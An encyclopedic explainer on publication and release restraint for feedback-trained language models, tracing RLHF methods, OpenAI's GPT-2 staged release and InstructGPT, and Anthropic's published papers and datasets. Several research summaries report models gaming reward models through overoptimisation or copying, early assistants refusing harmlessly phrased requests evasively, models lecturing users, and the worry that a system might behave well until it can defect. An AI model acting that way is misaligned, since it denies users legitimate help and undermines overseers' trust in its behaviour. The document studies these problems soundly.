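# Publication and release restraint for feedback-trained AI models

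## What feedback training is and what a lab can hold back

Publication and release restraint is the practice of withholding AI research or trained AI models from the public. Publication restraint applies to papers, data, code and technical details. Release restraint applies to the model itself, which a company may delay, open to a few selected users or keep in-house. Developers do this for several reasons, but the most relevant here is the fear of acceleration, which is that a disclosure will help the whole field reach a given level of capability sooner and leave less time to learn how to make systems at that level safe.

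The problem is sharpest for companies that build AI despite worrying about its dangers. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that some dangers may appear only in the most capable models and that some safety methods work only on large ones, so a safety lab needs models at or near the frontier, meaning the most capable at the time. But it also says that building and showing such models may hasten the dangers the lab was set up to prevent.

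Many of the disputed cases involve feedback training, which adjusts an already trained model by rewarding outputs that people or another model rate higher. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI researchers developed it partly as safety work, and the company later used it to train ChatGPT.

### How feedback training works

A language model is first trained to predict text. During this pretraining, the developer runs a huge amount of text through it, mostly from the web, and adjusts its weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that it gives a higher probability to the next word or word fragment. The resulting base model contains a lot of information but is awkward to use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, prompted with the start of a sentence about who was US president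 in 2006, answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline for internet gambling rules and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and related training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out what became the standard recipe for getting from the first behaviour to the second. Contractors write good answers to sample prompts, and the developer trains the base model to imitate them. The model then produces several answers to the same prompt, and contractors rank them. OpenAI showed its contractors four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer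 and returns a single number. Finally, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Comparisons are appealing because most people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one or define one with a formula. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) count this as the method's main advantage.

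The reward model learns from a loss, a number that training tries to make small. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss on one comparison is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. The function $\sigma$ turns a difference between two scores into a probability that a person would prefer the first answer. Only the difference counts: adding ten points to every score would change nothing.

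Suppose the reward model first gives answer A a score of 0.2 and answer B a score of 0.5. A's score minus B's is −0.3, which implies a 43% chance that a labeller prefers A. If the labeller picks A, the loss is 0.85, and training raises A's score relative to B's. If three in four labellers would choose A, the best-fitting difference is the logarithm of the odds, ln 3, or about 1.1 points. At that difference, the loss on a vote for A falls to 0.29. Such split votes are normal, and OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

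The reinforcement learning step then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

averaged over prompts and over the answers that the model in training, $\pi$, gives to them. Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, the one that has learned only from demonstrations. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from it. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer that has become twenty times likelier than it was at the start costs about 0.3 points of reward. Without the penalty, the algorithm would find odd answers that the reward model happens to overrate and produce more and more of them, since the reward is only a stand-in for what people want. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some ordinary pretraining, because feedback training on its own had made the model worse at several standard language tests.

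Neither formula requires a human judge. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's variant, replaces part of the human feedback with a model that compares answers against written principles. By the time of the 2026 cases, RLHF was one of several training stages. Lambert describes current practice as imitation, followed by preference training and then a newer kind of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

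### Why this is a hard case for restraint

The training that makes a model do what its developer wants also makes it do what a customer wants, so a lab worried about acceleration can't treat publishing the method as purely a gain for safety. Contractors at OpenAI preferred the answers of a small feedback-trained model to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size, and the feedback stage for OpenAI's largest version took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues reasonably presented this low computing requirement as good news for safety, since developers may not adopt a safety method that is expensive or weakens their models. But it also makes the method easier to copy for a rival who already has a strong base model. Ouyang and colleagues also warned that a model better at following its user's intentions is easier to misuse.

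Anthropic ran into this difficulty when it sorted its own research. It put work that makes models better at any sort of task under "capabilities" and said that it generally does not publish such work. It put RLHF in a separate category, "alignment capabilities", for methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless and are often economically valuable too. Anthropic acknowledged that people in AI safety disputed whether RLHF "really" was safety research. It answered that RLHF was, because later safety methods build on it and because proof that alignment work makes models more valuable may persuade other developers to invest in that work. The last argument concedes a good deal to the critics, since it relies on RLHF's commercial value to attract other developers.

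### What a lab can withhold

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of openness: no access outside the company, staged release, a hosted chat page, a programming interface, downloadable weights, and full publication of every component. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a similar scale and places Google's Flamingo at the closed end, Anthropic's Claude 4 behind a programming interface, and Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 among the models whose weights anyone can download.

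These ladders mostly rank access to the model. A lab that fears helping its rivals has more to decide, because it can publish a method but withhold the data, or sell a product but keep the method secret. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes what disclosing each component allows other people to do. The table follows that paper's guide for method, data, code, weights and technical details, and extends the same reasoning to the other rows.

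| What the lab can withhold | What a rival gains from it |
|---|---|
| Method: the algorithm, as a paper would describe it | No need to invent it; the rival must still find data, computing power and settings that work |
| Data: demonstrations, comparisons, instructions to labellers | Savings on collection, and a guide to getting good judgements out of paid workers |
| Code for training | The means to rebuild the model from scratch, given data and computing power |
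| Weights | The finished model: with its architecture, anyone can run it, alter it cheaply and strip out its safeguards |
| Programming interface | Answers to study, and possibly to train on; the lab can monitor use and cut it off |
| Product | The same answers in a more limited form, and evidence of what customers want |
| Demonstration | No working parts, only the knowledge that the thing can be done |
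| Technical details: model size, training settings, know-how | A way round expensive trial and error |

Releasing one part of a model can reveal another. Solaiman notes that outsiders worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by using a testing tool through the programming interface. A model's answers are also useful to competitors, and Meta's licence for Llama 2 forbade using them to train other large language models. Weights are the hardest part to share with only some people. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to selected researchers, and someone leaked them within about a week. A lab can quickly close an interface but, as Seger and colleagues stress, it cannot recall weights once they are out.

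The last row of the table is easy to underrate. Direct preference optimisation, a simpler way of training on comparisons without a separate reward model, was published in May 2023. According to Lambert, no model of much consequence used it until the autumn, and the breakthrough depended on somebody finding a lower learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights. In Lambert's view, open research groups generally struggle to reproduce the closed labs' basic techniques, or even to learn of them. Part of the reason is that they cannot afford the $100,000 to $1 million that a serious set of human comparisons may require.

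### How disclosure could speed up the field

A rival can copy a technique. This is the most direct route to acceleration, and the one that withholding code, data and settings obstructs.

A rival can also learn just that something works. Many plausible research ideas fail, and a successful demonstration shows every other group which one deserves its people and computers. This is why Anthropic said it tried to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities even when it published nothing. But rivals can be slow to act on what they learn. OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT with RLHF, yet Lambert recalls that many companies still doubted they needed it. A popular view at the time was that imitating good answers was enough.

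A third route is investment. An impressive product draws money and talent into the field, including into companies that learn nothing technical from it. The size of this effect is very uncertain. In the online discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant guessed that ChatGPT's effect on investment was around $10 billion. This money may speed up work unrelated to feedback training.

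Developers can also race, cutting time or safeguards because they expect rivals to get ahead. Racing requires no transfer of knowledge. A company that sees a competitor's launch may ship its own model before it finishes testing, and the competitor may do the same in return. Anthropic listed such races between companies or nations among the ways rapid progress could lead to the deployment of untrustworthy systems.

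The usual forms of secrecy therefore cover only part of the problem. A lab that launches a striking product without publishing a technical paper makes copying harder, but it still shows that the product works, attracts investors and alarms competitors. To avoid these effects, it would have to withhold the product and perhaps keep its existence secret.

That silence has a cost of its own, which people in the field call an overhang: a gap between what existing models can do and what the public has seen. An overhang can close in a sudden jump, when someone finally releases what several labs have had for a while, and governments, users and safety researchers then have to adjust all at once. (The same word often refers to unused computing power, which is a different matter.)

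Supporters of restraint argue that if safety research, testing and regulation need years, anything that slows the field helps, and a lab that believes its own warnings should not set a faster pace. Critics respond that rivals will make the same advances anyway, that delay builds up an overhang, and that secrecy keeps outside researchers from finding faults while concentrating power in a few companies. A safety-minded lab that holds back too much may also find itself studying obsolete models.

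In the LessWrong discussion, a critic argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers who developed it achieved nothing by doing so. The reply was that doing things sooner matters a great deal. That is a fair defence of the research, but it supports delay equally well, since waiting a few months can be worth it even when the end result is certain. Another commenter responded to the worry about an overhang by saying it would be better still if everyone decided not to rush on discovering the gap. That is true, but it needs agreement among competitors, which a single lab cannot bring about alone.

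### Acceleration, misuse and commercial advantage

Labs also hold things back for other reasons, which are easy to confuse because they often justify the same secrecy. One is to prevent misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons. Another is to protect a commercial lead. In 2023, Seger and colleagues attributed large labs' new restrictions on access to concerns about competition and misuse. Solaiman gave competition, intellectual property and misuse as the reasons for withholding the components that allow replication. Neither mentioned a wish to slow the field down, and Seger and colleagues counted faster progress among the recognised benefits of openness. Anthropic's 2023 statement is unusual in expressing such a wish outright: "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". But this is the company's account of its own motives, and the secrecy it justifies also benefits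 the company commercially.

A lab's actions can reveal more about its motives than its statements do, because different motives lead to different choices about particular items in the table. A lab worried about misuse is worried about what users will do, and it can largely address this through a programming interface with filters, monitoring and the power to ban people, or through a restricted launch to trusted customers. A company protecting its lead wants many paying customers and poorly informed competitors, so it will sell the product and keep secret how it was made. A lab afraid of acceleration has little reason to be content with either approach, since a successful launch sets off investment and racing however well the lab guards the details. It should be willing to hold back a model that is harmless in itself and would sell. It should also be more willing than a purely commercial company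 to share safety techniques that its competitors could use.

Withheld technical details are therefore weak evidence that a lab is concerned about acceleration, because any of the three motives would lead it to withhold them. A withheld product is better evidence. Giving up revenue is a costly signal, an action that shows intent credibly because it costs the actor something. But a lab may lose very little by withholding a model that isn't ready or is too expensive to run. Lambert attributes the failure of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as a consumer product largely to its size, which made it impractical to serve to millions of people. A lab with such a model could keep it in-house and call the decision caution.

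## OpenAI's human-feedback papers, 2017 to early 2022

OpenAI developed RLHF largely in public. Between June 2017 and March 2022, its researchers published four papers on the method, beginning with simulated robots and ending with InstructGPT, the closest forerunner of ChatGPT. In 2019, the company declined to release the full version of GPT-2, a language model trained without human feedback. OpenAI treated the two differently because it regarded feedback training as safety research and GPT-2 as something people might misuse.

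### Robots and Atari games

Reinforcement learning needs a reward that a computer can calculate, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, gave the example of a robot scrambling an egg. A person could score every attempt, but reinforcement learning systems practise for hundreds or thousands of hours, so constant scoring would be far too expensive. The researchers wanted to cut the human work by several orders of magnitude.

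The researchers trained a reward model on human comparisons and used it to score the system's behaviour. A person picked the better of two clips of that behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and had to keep judging new clips as the system changed. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, a system learning Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless rallies.

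With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons for each game. In Q*bert, it never got past the first level. In the racing game Enduro, it beat the same kind of algorithm trained on the real score, because people gave it credit for any progress towards overtaking other cars. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

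The most important number for later work was probably the cost, because it showed that human judgement had become cheap enough to use in training. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari run cost about $25.

OpenAI published the paper with videos of the results, and in August 2017 it released RL-Teacher, an open-source implementation. OpenAI had little reason to keep the method secret, because it was used to teach skills such as backflips.

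### The Charter and GPT-2

In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI said that it published most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". In the same clause, it predicted that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Feedback training turned out to be both safety research and a way of making models more useful, and the Charter had no rule for work of that kind.

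OpenAI first invoked the clause in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, or individual weights, and had been trained only to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI released a technical paper, code for generating text and a model less than a tenth of the size. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset.

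OpenAI's stated reason for withholding the full GPT-2 model was fear that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It did not list faster AI progress among its concerns. It did observe that nobody could control this kind of research without slowing AI progress as a whole, but it seems to have meant this as a drawback of control rather than a benefit. OpenAI expected other researchers to reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many groups did so at first and to gain time for a discussion about publishing.

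The full model came out nine months later, after three smaller ones.

| 2019 | Largest GPT-2 model released | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, and part of the training text |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release process, and a model legal agreement for sharing unreleased models |
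| November | 1.5 billion | Code, an updated report and a model for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI originally listed the three smaller models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. From May, it also shared the larger models privately with selected research partners.

OpenAI seems to have worked out this schedule as it went along. In February it promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and it introduced the term "staged release" in the May update. MIT Technology Review described the May announcement as a revision of OpenAI's stance. However, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company's own report, presented staged release as the policy from the beginning.

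### The replication of GPT-2

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters, but none of them had released a full-sized copy. Later that month, Gokaslan and Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, and their colleagues announced their own 1.5-billion-parameter version in *OpenGPT-2* and put its weights online. They pointed out that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being hard to replicate, and they released theirs partly to show that replication wasn't hard.

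The replication lag, the time from when a lab first shows a capability to when another group matches it, was therefore about six months. The public copy appeared more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also built a replica of GPT-2 and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. According to his account, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Google lent him specialised chips for the work. The published description of GPT-2 was good enough to work from, but he ran into many problems that he could not find documented anywhere and had to solve by trial and error.

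OpenAI withheld GPT-2's training dataset, so Gokaslan and Cohen made a public substitute, OpenWebText, to replicate the model. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), OpenWebText became the most downloaded of 20,000 open datasets on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, with a peak of about 1.2 million downloads in one month.

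It is hard to tell whether the delay prevented any misuse. Solaiman and colleagues monitored public forums and found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but little sign of anyone doing it. They thought media coverage of the February announcement had prompted much of the talk, which had declined by mid-May. They acknowledged that they could not easily observe governments or sophisticated criminals. Research partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that misuse was possible by training GPT-2 on extremist writings and getting it to produce similar propaganda.

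Replication weakened the case for delaying the full model's release. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy because OpenAI had already described the model and released smaller versions. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model. OpenAI gave this narrow gap as one reason for releasing the full version.

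Many academics had never accepted the case for withholding GPT-2. The day after OpenAI announced the model, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that language researchers had reacted largely negatively. Some said GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was holding it back to attract attention. OpenAI's chief executive later partly agreed. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the concern over GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", but credited that concern with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", the policy of releasing successive models so that society can adapt to each. His new principles have no equivalent of the Charter's clause on publishing.

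Altman had the benefit of hindsight, and a lack of visible misuse doesn't prove the precaution was foolish. But GPT-2 suggests that withholding a model does little to slow other developers. Several groups matched it within months, and the announcement probably brought it far more attention than a routine release would have.

### Feedback training for language models

In September 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest GPT-2, its researchers Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues published *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They used the 2017 method to steer the next-largest version, which had 774 million parameters. Contractors read four possible continuations of a book passage and chose the most cheerful or, in a separate experiment, the most vividly descriptive. After the model was trained on 5,000 such choices, people preferred its text to the original model's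 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

Summarising was harder. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model on 60,000 human judgements, and it learned to copy. Its summaries of news articles consisted of whole sentences from the source 98% of the time. Contractors preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 84% of news articles and 96% of Reddit posts, but they liked the first three sentences of the source even more. The researchers had not wanted the model to copy, and suspected that contractors rewarded copying because they used it as a quick test of accuracy.

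OpenAI released the paper, some of the human labels, and code for the simpler version of the method, in which people give all their feedback before the reinforcement learning starts. The code worked only with the smallest GPT-2 model, and OpenAI released feedback-trained versions of only that model. It did not release the feedback-trained 774-million-parameter models, although anyone could already download the original GPT-2 of that size.

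This paper is in some tension with the February announcement, in which OpenAI worried that language models were becoming "increasingly easy to steer" towards customised text. Ziegler and colleagues made them easier to steer, using a technique that a propagandist with access to GPT-2 and a few thousand human judgements could also have used. OpenAI published the technique while still withholding a model about twice the size of the one used in the paper.

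A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) made the most generous release of the series with *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They used Reddit posts again, with models built like GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor. To avoid more copying, they sent comparisons to contractors in large batches, trained the contractors closely and kept checking that their judgements matched the researchers' own. This took contractors thousands of hours. Training the larger of the two models, with 6.7 billion parameters, took the equivalent of about 320 days on a single graphics processor.

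Stiennon and colleagues got much better results. People preferred the summaries from their smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter model 61% of the time over those Reddit users had written for their own posts. People preferred the summaries from a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate those users, 43% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues also measured what happens when training optimizes too heavily for the reward model's scores. Summary quality rose at first and then fell, and eventually people liked the summaries with higher scores less than those with lower scores.

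"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" (2020) released all 64,832 summary comparisons, its evaluation data, and code for running the 1.3-billion-parameter models. The comparisons were useful to other groups because collecting them had been slow and expensive. The release did not include the larger model or the training code.

Stiennon and colleagues warned that malicious developers could use their method to make models that manipulate people's beliefs or foster dependence, and they saw "few obvious solutions". They published anyway because they thought the method would help keep more capable systems safe. They did not discuss faster AI progress as a harm.

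### InstructGPT

The 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues applied feedback training to a commercial product. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who had typed them into a test page for the company's programming interface. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to roughly 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's answers to 33,000. The reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

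People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was the same size, 85% of the time. When the researchers added examples of good answers to GPT-3's prompt, the figure was 71%. On tasks that required a model to stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But InstructGPT also followed harmful instructions more closely, and when told to write something toxic, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

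Ouyang and colleagues concluded from these results that, for the tasks OpenAI's customers wanted done, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training a larger model.

OpenAI described the method in detail but did not release the contractors' answers and rankings or the weights of any InstructGPT model. Customers could use the models through the paid interface. In 2020, by contrast, the company had released its whole set of comparisons. The new data was also much harder to recreate, because another lab would first need thousands of customers submitting real requests.

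Ouyang and colleagues repeated the familiar argument that such an interface makes it possible to monitor and stop misuse. They also said that it reduces transparency and gives more power to the company that sets the rules.

This arrangement fits the Charter well, since OpenAI shared the safety research and restricted the model. It fits a commercial motive equally well, because the company was selling access to the models it declined to release. It fits poorly with a fear of accelerating AI progress, because OpenAI told its rivals how to do feedback training and how well it worked on customers' tasks. Ouyang and colleagues, like Stiennon and colleagues, discussed misuse at some length and did not mention faster progress as a possible harm.

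### Christiano's reasons for the research

Paul Christiano was an author of all four papers and led the team behind the 2020 one. By the time InstructGPT appeared, he had left OpenAI for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit safety group. Safety motivated his work from the start. In 2017 he and his co-authors tied it to the concern that people cannot write down what they want from an AI system, and that a system pursuing a crude substitute could do harm. By 2020 the team hoped to train AI systems to help people judge future tasks that they would otherwise struggle to judge at all.

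Christiano gave a fuller account in a 2023 post about the impact of RLHF. He argued that the simplest plausible way to align an AI is for people to evaluate its actions and train it to do what they rate highly. He expected this to run into serious trouble eventually, because people can't always tell whether an action is good and because a dangerous system might behave well until it had a chance not to. But before 2017, many researchers had little interest in these deeper problems because they thought training on human judgements was too expensive. He wanted to get the basic version working so that people would start fixing its problems. The $36 estimate in the 2017 paper was a direct response to the objection about expense.

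This rationale also explains why he and his colleagues published. Christiano planned to change what other researchers worked on, so he could not do his research in private, as a lab that fears acceleration can.

Critics in the safety community replied that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling language models, and that safety researchers should have left it to others. They argued that if nobody else was in a hurry to develop it, commercial chatbots would have arrived later. One critic claimed that by the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, no capabilities-focused lab had built its own RLHF system except OpenAI and Anthropic, whose staff overlapped heavily with OpenAI's earlier team. This is somewhat overstated, since DeepMind had also trained a chatbot with human feedback by then. But DeepMind researchers had worked on the 2017 paper too, so their chatbot is weak evidence that RLHF would have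 spread as quickly without the safety researchers.

One of Christiano's two main arguments in response was that RLHF mattered less commercially than critics supposed, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. In the 2020 results, a feedback-trained model beat an imitator ten times its size, which appears to contradict him, but the imitator had learned from whatever summaries Reddit users happened to write. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that they could not afford the fairer test, against a model trained on an equivalent amount of high-quality human writing. His claim is therefore more defensible than the headline figures suggest, though the papers don't establish it.

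Christiano also argued that others would soon have developed similar methods. He pointed to John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman had moved to language models after GPT-3's success, and Christiano thought he would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. The critic answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if colleagues had argued forcefully against it. Neither can test what would have happened, so their estimates of how much time or investment was at stake differ.

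Christiano himself made the most damaging point against the early research. He had wanted RLHF to be a basis for more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, or breaking a hard question into parts that a person can check. He had expected these methods to give interesting results with models the size of GPT-3's mid-sized versions, but he estimated that he was off by about two orders of magnitude. Most of the follow-up work did not do well even on the full GPT-3, so safety researchers could have spent those years on methods suited to small models and waited for others to develop RLHF. He still stood by the work, and thought there was a stronger case that safety-minded researchers had done harm by helping to train large language models at all.

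## What Anthropic published about feedback training

Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on human preferences, left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021. The company took up feedback training almost immediately and published three long papers on it between December 2021 and December 2022. It did not publicly explain how it decided what to publish until March 2023.

### The three categories

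In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic sorted its research by purpose.

| Category | Purpose | Anthropic's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Make models better at any sort of task | More efficient language models, better reinforcement learning algorithms |
| Alignment capabilities | Find new ways to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless | RLHF, Constitutional AI, AI debate, automated red-teaming (provoking a model into bad behaviour in order to fix it) |
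| Alignment science | Find out whether models really are aligned, and whether today's methods will work on stronger ones | Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), tests written by models |

Anthropic's policy of generally not publishing applied only to capabilities research. The company made no equally explicit promise to publish its other research, though it described its output so far as a steady stream of safety research. The distinction between the two categories was only a default. An Anthropic employee who answered readers' questions at the time said that the company treated no research area as automatically safe to publish, weighed the safety benefit of each release against the risk of acceleration, and had a formal review for difficult cases.

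The categories also depend heavily on intention. Work on better reinforcement learning algorithms counts as capabilities research, while RLHF, which relies on such algorithms, counts as alignment research. An outsider could not always tell from a technical paper which category it belonged in.

### A long prompt and free comparisons

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, began with the simplest method they could think of. They wrote 14 fictional conversations in which an assistant behaves well, totalling about 4,600 words, and placed them before the user's input. They tried this on seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

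The prompt made the models' answers more helpful, honest and harmless, and larger models benefited more. It also made small models worse at other tasks, presumably because it confused them. Researchers call this kind of loss an "alignment tax". Large models did about as well on those tasks with the prompt as without it, and the absence of an alignment tax in large models became a main theme of Anthropic's later papers.

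In the rest of the paper, Askell and colleagues examined when learning from comparisons works better than imitating good examples. It worked much better when quality comes in degrees, as with summaries, but there was hardly any difference when an answer either passes or fails, as with code that has to pass a test.

The researchers also found a way to save on paid labelling. Stack Exchange and Reddit users vote on each other's posts, and Wikipedia editors reverse vandalism, so all three sites contain pairs of texts in which people have already shown a preference. The researchers first trained reward models on about 8.3 million pairs extracted from these sites. Large models then needed far fewer examples of the preferences the researchers cared about.

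Any company training a chatbot could use that information. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that their scaling comparisons "may also be useful for improving AI capabilities, without regard for safety", but published them because they thought safety required understanding how these systems work. They also published details of pretraining, including the computing power used for each size of model. Each model was trained on 400 billion tokens, or word fragments, of which 55% came from filtered web pages, 32% from internet books and 10% from Python code.

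### The helpful and harmless assistant

Four months later Anthropic moved from prompts to full RLHF. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used models of the same seven sizes. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, nearly always one with 52 billion parameters, and chose between two replies at each turn. In ordinary conversations they chose the more helpful and honest reply. In red-teaming conversations they tried to get the model to say something harmful and chose the more harmful reply.

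| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained to act as if it had the long prompt | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model, with a reward model choosing the best of several replies (usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | None |

The last batch came from what the researchers called online training. As models improve, comparisons between poor replies teach them less, so the team kept having crowdworkers compare replies from its newest models and retraining on the results. To test whether this helped, they trained two models on equal amounts of data, one using only the first batch and the other a mix of all three. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model.

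Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' labels only about 63% of the time, a rate they called poor by the standards of OpenAI's work. They had deliberately prioritized the quantity and variety of labels over checking them closely, and the training worked despite the noise.

The result on the alignment tax drew the most attention. Feedback training made the small models substantially worse on six standard tests of knowledge, reading and common sense. When they had to answer without worked examples, the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved on every test except a trivia quiz, and with examples they did about as well as before. Models already specialised in Python also became better at programming, although the feedback involved no code.

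Anthropic's larger models did well without the ordinary pretraining that OpenAI had mixed into InstructGPT's feedback stage. Bai and colleagues pointed out that the comparison between sizes may favor the large models, because almost all the feedback came from conversations with the 52-billion-parameter model.

Harmlessness was harder to train. Reward models trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the harmless reply, and vice versa. Some early assistants told users who showed any displeasure to seek professional help. The researchers attributed this to their own instructions, which had red-teamers always choose the more harmful reply. The resulting data showed the model what to avoid but contained few examples of thoughtful answers to bad requests, so refusing everything was the easiest way to score well.

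Anthropic released the helpfulness comparisons with the paper and the harmlessness comparisons later. OpenAI had withheld InstructGPT's data a month earlier. Bai and colleagues regretted that sharing such data was not standard practice. They argued that companies should publish alignment data and keep it separate from commercial data, because safety would suffer if alignment became part of a company's competitive advantage. They wrote that language models could do harm, but "it seems that no such argument can be made for alignment data".

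This goes too far, because Anthropic itself warned that anyone who can train a model to be harmless can "flip the sign" and train a harmful one. This had already happened by accident at OpenAI, where a bug in the 2019 work on GPT-2 reversed the reward and produced a fluent model that optimised for negative sentiment. A dataset that marks the more harmful of two replies is equally informative for training a harmless model or a harmful one. Releasing it is therefore justified only if the benefits outweigh the risks, which is plausible for models as weak as those of 2022.

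### Constitutional AI

The evasive answers led directly to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which replaced the human harmlessness labels with a model's judgements, guided by 16 written principles. The method still used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

Training began with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless. The researchers gave it a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer, such as a request for help with breaking into a neighbour's wifi. They then told it to criticise its answer using a randomly chosen principle and revise the answer accordingly. They repeated this four times for each of 182,831 prompts. A model had written about three-quarters of the prompts. The researchers then trained a fresh base model to imitate the revised answers.

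The second stage was RLHF with a separate model as the judge. The new model produced two answers to each harmful prompt, and the judge received both along with a principle and a multiple-choice question about which was better. The researchers used the probabilities the judge gave to the two options as the label, rather than just its choice. If the judge put 70% on answer A, the reward model learned to score A higher than B by the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points.

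The researchers also let the judge write out its reasoning before choosing. This made its choices more accurate but pushed its probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and models trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. They got better behaviour by forcing every probability to between 40% and 60%, which limits the target difference for any pair to about 0.4 points.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting 52-billion-parameter models more harmless than those trained on human labels, and the models almost never gave evasive answers. Part of this advantage came from new instructions telling crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained the objection to a request over answers that merely refused it, while the older models had learned from data that rewarded refusal. With too much training, the models also began to lecture users or tell them that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

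Anthropic published the principles, the example prompts and samples of the models' answers. Bai and colleagues argued that a short list of rules is easier to inspect than tens of thousands of labels, which nobody can read and summarise. They also admitted that the method makes it easier to train "pernicious systems", and that developers who need fewer human labellers may release models that no person has examined closely.

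The researchers disclosed less about the base models, saying that they had improved since the April paper but not explaining in the main text what had changed. Anthropic also withheld the weights of the models in all three papers and the engineering that let it train them efficiently. This fits the policy it later wrote down. Several of its founders had worked on scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably with more computing power and data, and they thought computing power was probably the most important factor in AI progress. A company with that view would guard its pretraining more closely than its feedback methods.

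### Who used the data

Meta was the most prominent user. Its paper *Llama 2* (2023) lists 122,387 helpfulness and 43,966 harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic among the data for its reward models. Meta used these and other public datasets to start training its reward models while it was still collecting its own comparisons.

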